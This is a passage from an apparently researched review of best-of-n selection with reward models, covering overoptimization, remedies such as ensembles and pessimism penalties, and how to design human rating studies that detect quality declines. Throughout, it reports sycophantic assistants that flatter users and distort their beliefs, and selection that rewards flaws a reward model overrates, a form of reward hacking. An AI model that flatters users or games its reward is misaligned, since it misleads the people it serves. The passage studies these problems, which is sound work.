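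Human preferences do not explain all the sycophancy in finished models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training and found that sycophancy was largely in place before preference training began. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. In best-of-n, the candidates may therefore be sycophantic before any reward model scores them.

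### Can taste be wrong?

All these cases assume some standard besides what raters prefer, and a critic can object that matters of taste have no such standard. If people like the selected story more than the alternatives, it is the better story for them, and a researcher who calls their preference an error is only substituting another taste. On this view, whatever people fail to notice doesn't matter, so overoptimization in subjective domains can't be hidden.

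The objection is right that an expert's dislike of a popular paragraph does not show that its readers are mistaken. But much of what passes for taste includes factual claims. A summary can misreport an article, a translation can say that goods are out of stock when they are not, and an essay can cite a study that does not exist. Readers who prefer the false version usually do so because they think it is true. Telling them the facts would change many of their choices, so correcting them applies a standard they already accept.

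Even where there are no facts to check, people's first judgments can be compared with the ones they reach after reflection. The OpenAI researchers who compared summaries in 2020 agreed with one another much more after discussing them, so some of them must have changed their minds. A reader may enjoy a story's opening line and tire of it when the next ten stories begin the same way. In both cases, the later judgment deserves more weight because people had more information or more time when they revised the first one.

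Users' later regret is another sign of error, especially in personal advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. In 0.018% of conversations, there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret at following the advice. The researchers consider this a lower bound because many people who regret advice never go back to tell the assistant.

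Experiments have found effects of sycophancy that immediate ratings miss. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an assistant. Those with a sycophantic assistant were about 25% more convinced afterward that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses 9% higher in quality, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people assigned to a sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those assigned to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

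These outcomes are weaker standards than factual truth. No outsider knew who was right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologize. In related experiments, Cheng and colleagues used invented dilemmas based on real posts where a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. That judgment is informative, but it is also a collection of preferences. A small drop in social satisfaction is closer to something participants would want to avoid, though many might accept it in return for feeling understood.

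In some cases, people's preference is the only standard. Suppose people choose the more colorful of two pictures, both of which are accurate and include everything they asked for. They look for as long as they like, hear the arguments for the other picture, and still prefer the colorful one a year later. If a larger n gives them more such pictures and the pictures' win rate keeps rising, selection has worked. Critics who find the pictures garish have no grounds for saying that the people who like them are mistaken.

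## Predicting and limiting the damage from selection

To keep strong selection from making outputs worse, a developer can try to find a safe n in advance or change the selection rule. Researchers have studied both approaches, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer.

### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Held-out accuracy barely registers errors at the very top of the scores, where a large n finds its winner. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show with one formula when such errors make selection harmful. Let q(u) be the average quality of outputs at percentile u of the reward score. The average quality of the selected output is then

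V(n) = ∫₀¹ q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

If q rises all the way to the top, more selection never lowers average quality, V. If q turns down once near the top, V can turn down at most once as n grows. The closer q's downturn is to the top, the larger n must be before V starts to fall, so a test with 32 candidates per prompt can't show what happens at n = 2,048.

Two reward models can be equally accurate but differ in how q behaves near the top. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. For every pairing, they compared the gain from selecting with the proxy to the gain from selecting with the gold model. The proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation with this comparison of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies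 of similar accuracy behaved differently under stronger selection. The gold scores hardly fell with one gold model, but fell for nearly every proxy with another.

A correlation of 0.75 is still quite useful, and some of the evidence favors ordinary accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that the most informative test pairs for best-of-n compared a middling answer with a poor one. Pairs of good and middling answers were more informative for reinforcement learning, which optimizes harder.

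Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 candidates per problem. They measured whether the top-scoring eighth of candidates was better than average. It was worse in six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all of them in programming. When this measure was used to predict where a lower n would help, it had a 98% chance of ranking a case where it would above one where it would not. The figure for ordinary ranking accuracy was 97%. So at n = 32, a reward model whose top-scoring answers are worse than average usually ranks answers poorly overall too. The top-eighth measure should have a larger advantage at larger n, where the highest scores matter more, but this experiment could not test that.

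### Better tests, and a check against human votes

The choice of test pairs matters at least as much as the measure. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the scores of 14 reward models drifted from the true accuracy of the selected answers to math problems as n grew. It then checked which of 16 test designs predicted this drift.

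One design copied the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used test, by pairing a correct human solution with a wrong one from GPT-4. Results on it explained only 1 to 3% of the variation in drift. The human solutions were about half as long as typical machine ones, so a reward model could separate the two by style. Results on the best design explained 84 to 94%. It used three correct and three incorrect answers from many different models, and a reward model passed only if it scored every correct answer above every incorrect one. A similar test for stories could use several good and several bad stories per prompt, matched for length.

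Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a test solely to predict this drift. The designs that predicted it best were not the best at predicting the results of reinforcement learning.

Only one of these projects checked its predictions against people. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes Preference Proxy Evaluations, a test built from 16,038 human votes and a set of problems with checkable answers. Nine reward models each chose from an average of 16 answers per prompt across 8,000 prompts. The team trained a separate copy of one 8-billion-parameter model on each reward model's choices, and visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

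Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best predictor of those votes, ahead of measures based on checkable answers. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt. These categories may matter most because training can exploit any weakness. But with only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95, and the team chose this way of combining categories after trying many.

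The copy trained with the best reward model should beat the untrained model in about 55% of votes. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. The project's paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), reports that RewardBench scores for top reward models correlated negatively with the results after training, so RewardBench would not have identified these failures.

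These votes are the best human evidence that accuracy is worth measuring. But the voters judged models after training, not outputs chosen by best-of-n selection, so the votes don't show which values of n are safe.

### Good and bad outputs compete at the top

Another approach is to predict the peak from the scores themselves. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one, where best-of-n succeeds if the correct answer scores higher.

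Suppose that the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers with μ_w and σ_w. At small n, the averages decide the contest, so selection helps if μ_c is larger than μ_w. At large n the spreads decide it, because the group with the larger spread produces the more extreme scores. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

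n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

With a gap of one point between the averages and σ_c = 1, n* is about 23 if σ_w = 1.4, about 260 if σ_w = 1.3, and about 270,000 if σ_w = 1.2. A small difference in spread thus determines whether a reward model fails at n = 64 or never fails in practice.

The formula requires knowing which answers are correct. Yano and colleagues avoid this requirement by drawing at least 32 candidates and fitting two overlapping normal distributions to their scores. They treat the higher-scoring group as correct and the lower-scoring group as incorrect. If the lower-scoring group has the larger spread, they calculate n* and stop sampling once they have drawn that many candidates.

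A test of the stopping rule covered 2,878 combinations of problem and generator, with 10,000 answers each, graded against an answer key. On problems where selection eventually did harm, accuracy with one 8-billion-parameter reward model fell from 15.7% at n = 32 to 4.9% at n = 8,192. With the rule, it still fell, but only to 8.6%. Over all problems, accuracy at the largest n was about 39% with or without the rule, but the rule used 28% fewer samples.

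One reason may be that 32 scores are too few. Even if all 32 belonged to one group, the standard error of its spread would be about 12%, which is enough to move n* from hundreds of thousands to a few dozen. Identifying the two groups also involves a guess. In 11% of the test cases, incorrect answers scored higher on average than correct ones. Gui and colleagues found that another warning sign based on scores alone, the spread among the top scores, did worse than chance. Scores can form the same overall pattern whether the top-scoring outputs are good or bad.

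Yano and colleagues restrict their theory to problems with checkable answers and leave open-ended tasks, such as story writing, to later work. Stories don't divide into correct and incorrect ones. A program could still fit two groups to their scores, but the higher-scoring group might just be the longer stories.

### Several reward models instead of one

If a developer can't predict the safe n, a more cautious selection rule may help. One option is to score every candidate with an ensemble of reward models, then select by the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

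Suppose three reward models give one candidate scores of 3.0, 1.2 and 1.5, and another 2.6, 2.4 and 2.5. The first candidate wins if only the first model's score is used. If candidates are compared by their lowest scores, the second wins, because 2.4 is higher than 1.2.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a separate gold model to score the selected responses. Ranking responses by the lowest score from any model in the ensemble, or penalizing disagreement between the models, nearly eliminated the decline in gold score under best-of-n, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

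Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. Using automatic judges, they found that ensembles reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first stage of training, on general text) than when they differed only in the final stage. Even then, some errors remained because every member made them. In the tests of a helpful assistant, for example, optimization made more of the answers lists, and every member gave those answers high scores. An ensemble trained on the same raters' choices likewise offers no protection from a flaw those raters like.

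### Softer choices and penalties

Soft best-of-n picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the candidate's score, so the top-scoring candidate isn't always chosen. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes a simpler version that picks at random among the top N/M of N candidates. With N = 640 and M = 64, it picks one of the top ten. Drawing more candidates doesn't raise selection pressure above the level set by M.

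Other rules penalize unusual outputs, on the theory that reward models are least reliable on text unlike their training data. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a rule that adds the generator's log-probability for each output to the reward score, so an output the generator would rarely write needs a higher reward score to win. Jinnai and colleagues instead reward similarity to the other candidates, as in minimum Bayes risk decoding.

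Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize outputs that look unusual to the reward model. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical outputs. On an unusual output the small network makes larger errors, so its error serves as a measure of how little the score can be trusted. The rule then selects the candidate with the highest value of

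score − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers call this approach pessimism, because it assumes that an uncertain score is too high.

In an invented example, a reward model scores five endings for a short story. It overrates Ending A, which is full of striking images that don't fit the plot.

| Ending | Reward score | Prediction error | Readers' rating (0–10) | Chance under soft selection (β = 1) | Score after penalty (λ = 0.5) |
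|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3 | 40% | 2.00 |
| B | 2.6 | 0.4 | 8 | 27% | 2.40 |
| C | 2.3 | 0.3 | 7 | 20% | 2.15 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.2 | 4 | 9% | 1.40 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 4% | 0.55 |

Ordinary best-of-5 picks A, which readers rate 3. Soft selection picks A only 40% of the time, and its picks average 5.2, a little above the 4.8 average for a random pick. Choosing at random among the top three raises the average to 6.0. Penalized selection picks B, which readers rate 8.

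This result depends on the settings and on A being bad. At β = 5, soft selection picks A 86% of the time, and penalized selection still picks A when λ is below 0.25. If A were an unusual ending that readers rated 9, ordinary selection would get 9, penalized selection 8 and soft selection 7.6. The scores and prediction errors would be the same whether A was good or bad, so the developer would need readers' ratings to choose a rule.

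Gui and colleagues compared a soft selection rule with using a smaller n. On the six combinations where the highest-scoring candidates were bad, each method improved accuracy by about nine percentage points over best-of-32, so soft selection may offer little that a smaller n doesn't. In a robotics test with 75 candidates, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that no single β was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations, and calls the benefit modest.

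Pessimism had larger effects. Yu and colleagues tested it with a 3-billion-parameter generator and answer keys. They trained the small network only on problems from the first set in the table. The table gives accuracy at n = 512.

| Problems | Reward score only | Score with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
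| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward score and picking the most typical answer. This beat the combination on two of the three sets, so including the reward score made selection worse there. Part of the improvement therefore comes from no longer relying on a bad reward model.

Typicality is also a better sign of quality in mathematics than in fiction. Correct solutions to a school problem tend to resemble one another, but a story that resembles the generator's other stories may be one that readers are tired of. A penalty on unusual text would favor that story and would not lower the score of a candidate for a flaw that is common among the others.

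### Optimal for average quality or for win rate

Theorists disagree about whether ordinary best-of-n needs replacing. Huang, Block and colleagues proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that it can be suboptimal even with the best n. They proposed a more complicated rule that penalizes outputs unlikely under the generator, and proved that its performance doesn't decline as n grows. They aimed to maximize expected reward, meaning the average true quality of the selected output.

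Sriraman and Block reach a different verdict with win rate as the goal. (Block is an author of both papers.) Let ε be the share of ordinary pairs that the reward model orders wrongly. They compare best-of-n with some better model that the developer would like to match, and prove that its win rate falls short by at most about

n · ε · log(1/ε) + (a term for good outputs too rare to find in n samples).

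The first term of the guarantee grows with n, because stronger selection picks up more of the reward model's errors. The second shrinks, because more samples include more of the rare good outputs. When n balances the two terms, no rule that uses only the samples and their scores can guarantee a substantially better result. Best-of-n is therefore close to optimal for win rate, but only if n is well chosen. Choosing at random among the top N/M of N samples has a similar guarantee, with M in place of n in the first term, so drawing more samples does no harm, though the developer must still choose M.

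The two results are compatible because win rate doesn't measure the size of a loss. Suppose one selector improves the output by 1 point in 90% of cases and worsens it by 20 points in the other 10%. Its win rate is 90%, but it lowers quality by 1.1 points on average. Another selector improves the output by 1 point in 70% of cases and worsens it by 1 point in the other 30%. It wins less often but raises average quality by 0.4 points. The proof that best-of-n is suboptimal relies on rare outputs with very large errors, which hardly affect win rate.

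The right goal depends on the use. Someone choosing a bedtime story loses little from an occasional dull one, so win rate is a reasonable goal. A company translating contracts should care more about rare, severe mistakes. Sriraman and Block add that people usually supply only comparisons, which give no natural unit for expected reward. Any win rate must be based on true quality. As *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes, best-of-n reaches a win rate of n/(n + 1) when the same reward model is used to select and judge the responses, however bad they are.

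Neither theory gives a safe n for a real reward model. If ε is one third, as for a typical reward model on ordinary pairs, the first term of the bound exceeds 1 at n = 3, ignoring an unspecified constant. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, so from there on the bound guarantees nothing. Experiments so far favor the simple rule. Sriraman and Block report that in the tests by Huang and colleagues, ordinary best-of-n with a tuned n mostly either beat the complicated rule or matched it with fewer samples.

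### Remedies that people have judged

People have judged the output of two of these remedies, both in translation. Kovacs and colleagues chose translations by their average ranking across many metrics, which works like an ensemble. The other remedy, minimum Bayes risk decoding, favors typical candidates. Both produced better translations in some human tests, but those tests didn't vary n, so they don't show that either remedy prevents a decline as n grows.

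Researchers tested soft selection and the pessimism penalty using answer keys, automatic success checks or gold models. They do not appear to have asked readers or viewers whether either rule picks better stories, summaries or pictures. A researcher could run a first test without collecting new judgments by applying each rule to the stories that people fully ranked for Xia and colleagues.

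## What a panel of crowdworkers can and cannot detect

Only people can show whether a selection rule picks better stories or pictures, but every panel of raters has a margin of error. Most human studies of best-of-n are too small to detect a mild decline in quality. Some errors also go undetected no matter how many raters take part.

### The margin of error on 56.4%

In LitBench, crowdworkers preferred the story the reward model ranked highest out of 64 over the one it ranked lowest 56.4% of the time. They made about 460 judgments, 10 to 13 for each of 40 pairs. If these judgments were all independent, the standard error would be √(0.564 × 0.436 / 460), or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from 51.9% to 60.9%, so the reward model would have done better than chance.

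But about a dozen people read the same two stories. If one story is clearly better, most of them choose it, and a lucky guess by the reward model earns it a dozen agreements instead of one. The within-pair correlation r measures how alike judgments of the same pair are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than judgments of different pairs, and 1 if everyone always agrees. With k raters per pair, the standard error grows by a factor of

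√(1 + (k − 1)r).

If the correlation r is 0.2, then with 11.5 raters per pair the standard error is 4.1 points, and the interval, 48.4% to 64.4%, includes 50%. This calculation is only an illustration, because Fein and colleagues report neither an interval nor a correlation. The table shows results for other values of r. When each side wins about half the votes, r roughly equals kappa, so two of the rows use the agreement on writing quality that *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reports among general readers (0.08) and MFA-trained readers (0.41).

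| Within-pair correlation | Independent judgments that 460 are worth | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 460 | 2.3 | 51.9–60.9% |
| 0.08 | 250 | 3.1 | 50.3–62.5% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 4.1 | 48.4–64.4% |
| 0.41 | 87 | 5.3 | 46.0–66.8% |

The study may therefore not show that the reward model beats chance on these stories. But even the widest interval reaches only 67%, far below the 89% expected with ρ = 0.5 and moderate rater noise.

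Ignoring such groups of related data can make the standard error far too small. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that on a reading test where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

Judgments by the same person can also be related. Each of LitBench's 46 workers judged about ten pairs, and some may share the reward model's taste more than others. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by resampling real ratings and testing whether the samples could distinguish a model from a slightly worse one. In one dataset, 123 people had rated the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, drawing raters separately for each conversation gave a p-value (the chance of seeing so large a difference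 if the models were equally good) of 0.019. Keeping each rater's answers together raised it to 0.045. In another dataset, the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, and accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

### Why a mild decline goes unnoticed

A study needs about 540 independent judgments for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 56% from 50%. For a 90% chance, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the rule n ≈ 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance from 50%, so a rate of 56% requires 731 judgments. If each pair of stories has 11.5 raters and judgments of the same pair correlate at r = 0.2, an 80% chance requires about 1,700 judgments instead of 540, spread over about 145 pairs.

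A decline is much harder to detect, because the study has to measure two win rates and compare them. Distinguishing 60% from 58% takes about 9,500 independent judgments at each n. (The 5,000 per point in the earlier example give only about an even chance of detecting the fall.)

Suppose a study collects 500 judgments at each n and the true win rate falls from 60% to 58%. The study has about a 9% chance of finding a significant fall, and about a quarter of the time the larger n will appear better. Only a measured fall of six points or more would be significant, so any significant fall it found would be at least three times the true size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns of the same problem in language research generally, where significant improvements from small samples tend to exaggerate or reverse the true effect.

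Best-of-n curves are nearly flat around their peak, so a slow decline in quality over a wide range of n can go undetected in any one study. Lee stresses that failing to find a difference does not show that two systems are equal. If outputs chosen at n = 64 and n = 2,048 each won 60% of 500 comparisons, the data would still be consistent with a true fall of six points in win rate.

### Which comparison shows a decline

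LitBench's comparison of the best story with the worst would not have revealed a decline even with many more judgments, because an overrated winner usually still beats the worst story. The table lists what each design can detect.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Result if quality falls past the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | Does the score carry any signal? | Agreement can stay high or rise |
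| Best against a random draw, at one n | Does selection help at this n? | A single win rate, which shows no trend |
| Best against a random draw, at several n | How does the benefit change with n? | The win rate falls |
| Best of n against best of a larger n | Does the extra selection help? | The larger n wins less than half the time |
| Best against runner-up | Can the score still rank the top candidates? | Near 50%, with or without a decline |

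Comparing two selected outputs directly takes about a quarter as many judgments as comparing each with random draws, because the study then measures one win rate instead of two and compares it with exactly 50%. The next table gives the total number of independent judgments needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall, assuming raters are equally noisy in every comparison.

| Win rate against a random draw falls from 60% to | Each output against random draws | The two selected outputs against each other |
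|---|---|---|
| 40% | 190 | 50 |
| 50% | 770 | 190 |
| 55% | 3,100 | 760 |
| 58% | 19,000 | 4,700 |
| 59% | 76,000 | 18,500 |

A small panel can thus catch a collapse, but even the better design needs thousands of judgments to find a fall of two points.

The same number of judgments also gives a more precise estimate when it is spread over more prompts, with fewer raters per prompt. With 480 judgments and r = 0.2, the standard error is 4.1 points for 12 raters on each of 40 pairs, 2.7 for three raters on each of 160 pairs, and 2.3 for one rater on each of 480 pairs. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same in translation, where one rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings per document on half as many documents. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found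 that adding items was better than adding ratings per item when the measure was a count of wins.

Pandita and colleagues instead recommend more raters per item, but many of their measures test whether a model reproduces the full spread of human opinion. That spread matters for taste, because a 60% win rate could mean that nearly everyone slightly prefers the selected story, or that 60% of readers love it and 40% hate it. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), raters split almost evenly over about a quarter of the conversations they checked for safety. Five raters would often miss such a split, because they vote 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 more than a third of the time even when opinion is evenly divided. A study can therefore use one or two raters for most prompts and many raters for a small subset.

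### A protocol for finding the peak

The following study could test a reward model for short stories up to n = 2,048.

1. Take 1,200 prompts and generate 2,048 stories for each, in a fixed random order. Record which story the reward model scores highest among the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 2,048. Each pool contains the smaller ones, and every n uses the same prompts, so differences between prompts don't distort the comparison.
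2. Compare the winners at neighboring sizes: 1 with 4, 4 with 16, 16 with 64, and 64 with 2,048. The best of 16 is still the best of 64 for a quarter of prompts. Count those cases as ties without asking anyone.
3. Give each remaining pair to two raters, in random order. Let no rater judge more than 20 pairs, or two pairs from the same prompt. This takes about 7,700 judgments and at least 390 raters.
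4. Name the main comparison in advance, for example 64 against 2,048. Four separate tests at the usual 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm.
5. Calculate the margin of error by resampling whole prompts and whole raters, so that related judgments stay together.

With r = 0.2 and no further correlation within raters, the main comparison would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a decline if the winner from 2,048 beat the winner from 64 only 47% of the time, which corresponds to the win rate against a random draw falling from 60% to 57%. Having two raters judge each pair, instead of one rater per pair and twice as many prompts, raises the standard error by about a tenth but makes it possible to measure how often raters agree. At five minutes a pair and the $12 an hour that LitBench paid, the work would take about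 640 hours and cost about $7,700 before platform fees.

The study also needs a rater ceiling, which is the best result any selection method could be expected to achieve with these stories and readers. For 150 of the prompts, three people could rank the first eight stories. New raters could then compare both the group's favorite and the reward model's choice with a random story from the eight. If the group's favorite wins only 55% of the time, either the stories are too similar or tastes differ too much for selection to help. If it wins 75% of the time and the reward model's choice wins 55%, the problem is the reward model.

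Some raters should also judge a few pairs again a week later. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* found that 19 people who took part in two rounds sometimes contradicted their earlier answers. This inconsistency limits how well any selector can match a reader's choices, however accurately it models their taste.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends a pilot study, practice rounds and short sessions to reduce careless errors. It also warns against defining a vague idea too strictly. In one case it describes, researchers sorting television programs by violence put so much emphasis on agreement that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Instructions that define a good story in detail could likewise lead raters to agree on something few readers care about.

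### Crowdworkers who ask a chatbot

These calculations assume that people make the judgments themselves. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues checked this assumption on Prolific, where LitBench found its raters, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with 712,930 submissions to studies. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions. The share of submissions made with AI help could be higher, because most of the workers also used other chatbots, which the researchers couldn't see.

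Just over half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the kind of response a preference study collects. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended text. Workers also risked little by using AI, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 reviewed cases where the instructions clearly prohibited it.

Suspected AI use varies widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms in 2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected AI use by 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a larger study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person probably didn't write, compared with about 16% of 400 responses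 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded that study and built its detector, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders cannot test the tool. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) had built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of data-quality checks.

A modest share of chatbot answers could hide a decline in human preference for the selected stories, because a chatbot may favor the same flaws as the reward model. Suppose people choose the selected story over a random one 60% of the time at n = 64 and 58% at n = 2,048, while a chatbot chooses it 60% and 90% of the time. If the chatbot supplied 8% of the answers, the measured win rate would rise from 60% to 60.6%. If it supplied 1%, the rate would fall to 58.3%.

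Screening can improve the data, but it can also make it worse. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because the suspected AI users clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of the answers were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three screening methods on a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 people. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but matching people to voter records increased error because it removed genuine respondents.

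In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Limiting each rater to 20 pairs, as in the protocol above, therefore also limits the harm one such worker can do.

### What more raters cannot fix

Adding raters makes the estimate of the panel's preference more precise, but it doesn't correct an error that the raters share. Suppose informed readers would choose the selected text 45% of the time, but a confident tone raises its win rate among crowdworkers to 55%. Increasing the number of independent judgments from 460 to 46,000 would narrow the 95% interval from about 50% to 60% down to 54.5% to 55.5%, which still excludes the informed readers' 45%.

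The same problem arises with facts that raters can't check, such as whether a translation from a language they don't know is accurate. The money for extra raters would be better spent on a few specialists with the sources and time to check a random sample of the selected outputs at each n.

Length is less clear-cut, because a longer story may be better. If the selected stories get longer as n grows, a researcher can calculate the win rate separately for pairs of nearly equal length. If the gain disappears in those pairs, it came with the extra length. This comparison doesn't show whether the extra words improved the stories or merely impressed the raters. An editor could test that by cutting the longer story and asking new raters to compare the shortened version with the original.

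A crowdworker who sees one selected output at a time can't detect repetition across outputs. Suppose 2% of a model's stories end with the same twist, and the reward model always scores those stories highest. If each selected story is the best of 64 samples, 73% of the selected stories will end with that twist. Each reader may enjoy it, and the win rate will be high, but anyone who reads ten of the selected stories will see it about seven times.

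In Xu and Malkin's data, a typical AI-assisted survey answer mentioned four themes and a typical human answer mentioned one, so each AI-assisted answer looked richer on its own. As a group, however, the AI-assisted answers were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35 for the human answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had seen AI-written answers, and 14 of the 44 had noticed them partly because different workers' answers were so similar.

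Researchers can test for sameness among selected outputs by showing each rater sets of them. For example, a rater could see the openings and plot summaries of ten stories chosen at n = 4 and ten chosen at n = 2,048, and say which set they would rather read.

Adding crowdworkers to a panel also measures general readers' preferences more precisely, but it doesn't bring those preferences closer to experts'. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared writing by people from MFA programs with machine imitations of the same authors. When the machine text came from ordinary prompting, experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time, 38.7 percentage points more often than general readers did.

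The gap between the two groups shrank to 6.7 points, which was not significant, when the researchers trained a model on each author's books. But each group had only 90 majority votes, too few to reliably detect even a 15-point gap. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, which has a very similar design, analyzed 10,920 individual judgments and did find a significant difference. General readers chose the trained model's text for quality about 70% of the time, and MFA-trained readers about 58%.

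### What crowd panels do well

Crowdworkers reliably catch gross failures. When Hosking and colleagues paired a text with one written for a different request, crowdworkers rated the mismatched text lower more than 97% of the time. If strong selection began to return stories that ignored the prompt, or garbled summaries like those OpenAI's reinforcement learning produced in 2020, crowdworkers would probably notice within a few dozen comparisons.

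Crowdworkers are also closer than a panel of novelists to the people who will read most selected texts. Marco and colleagues list six earlier comparisons of human and machine writing. Two asked average readers, who preferred the machine's work, and two asked literary experts, who preferred the professional writers' work. A company that makes bedtime stories for the general public has good reason to follow the average readers. For tasks with clearer answers, non-experts' combined judgments can replace expertise. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research from 2008 in which they matched experts' judgments on several language tasks, although professional translators and crowdworkers later ranked translation systems quite differently.

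Newly recruited raters also had no part in training the reward model, so although they may share its trainers' tastes, they are unlikely to share mistakes the model made on its own. For example, almost any reader would notice a title printed twice, an error that the larger reward model from 2020 often failed to penalize. Raters keep this advantage only if they read the texts themselves.
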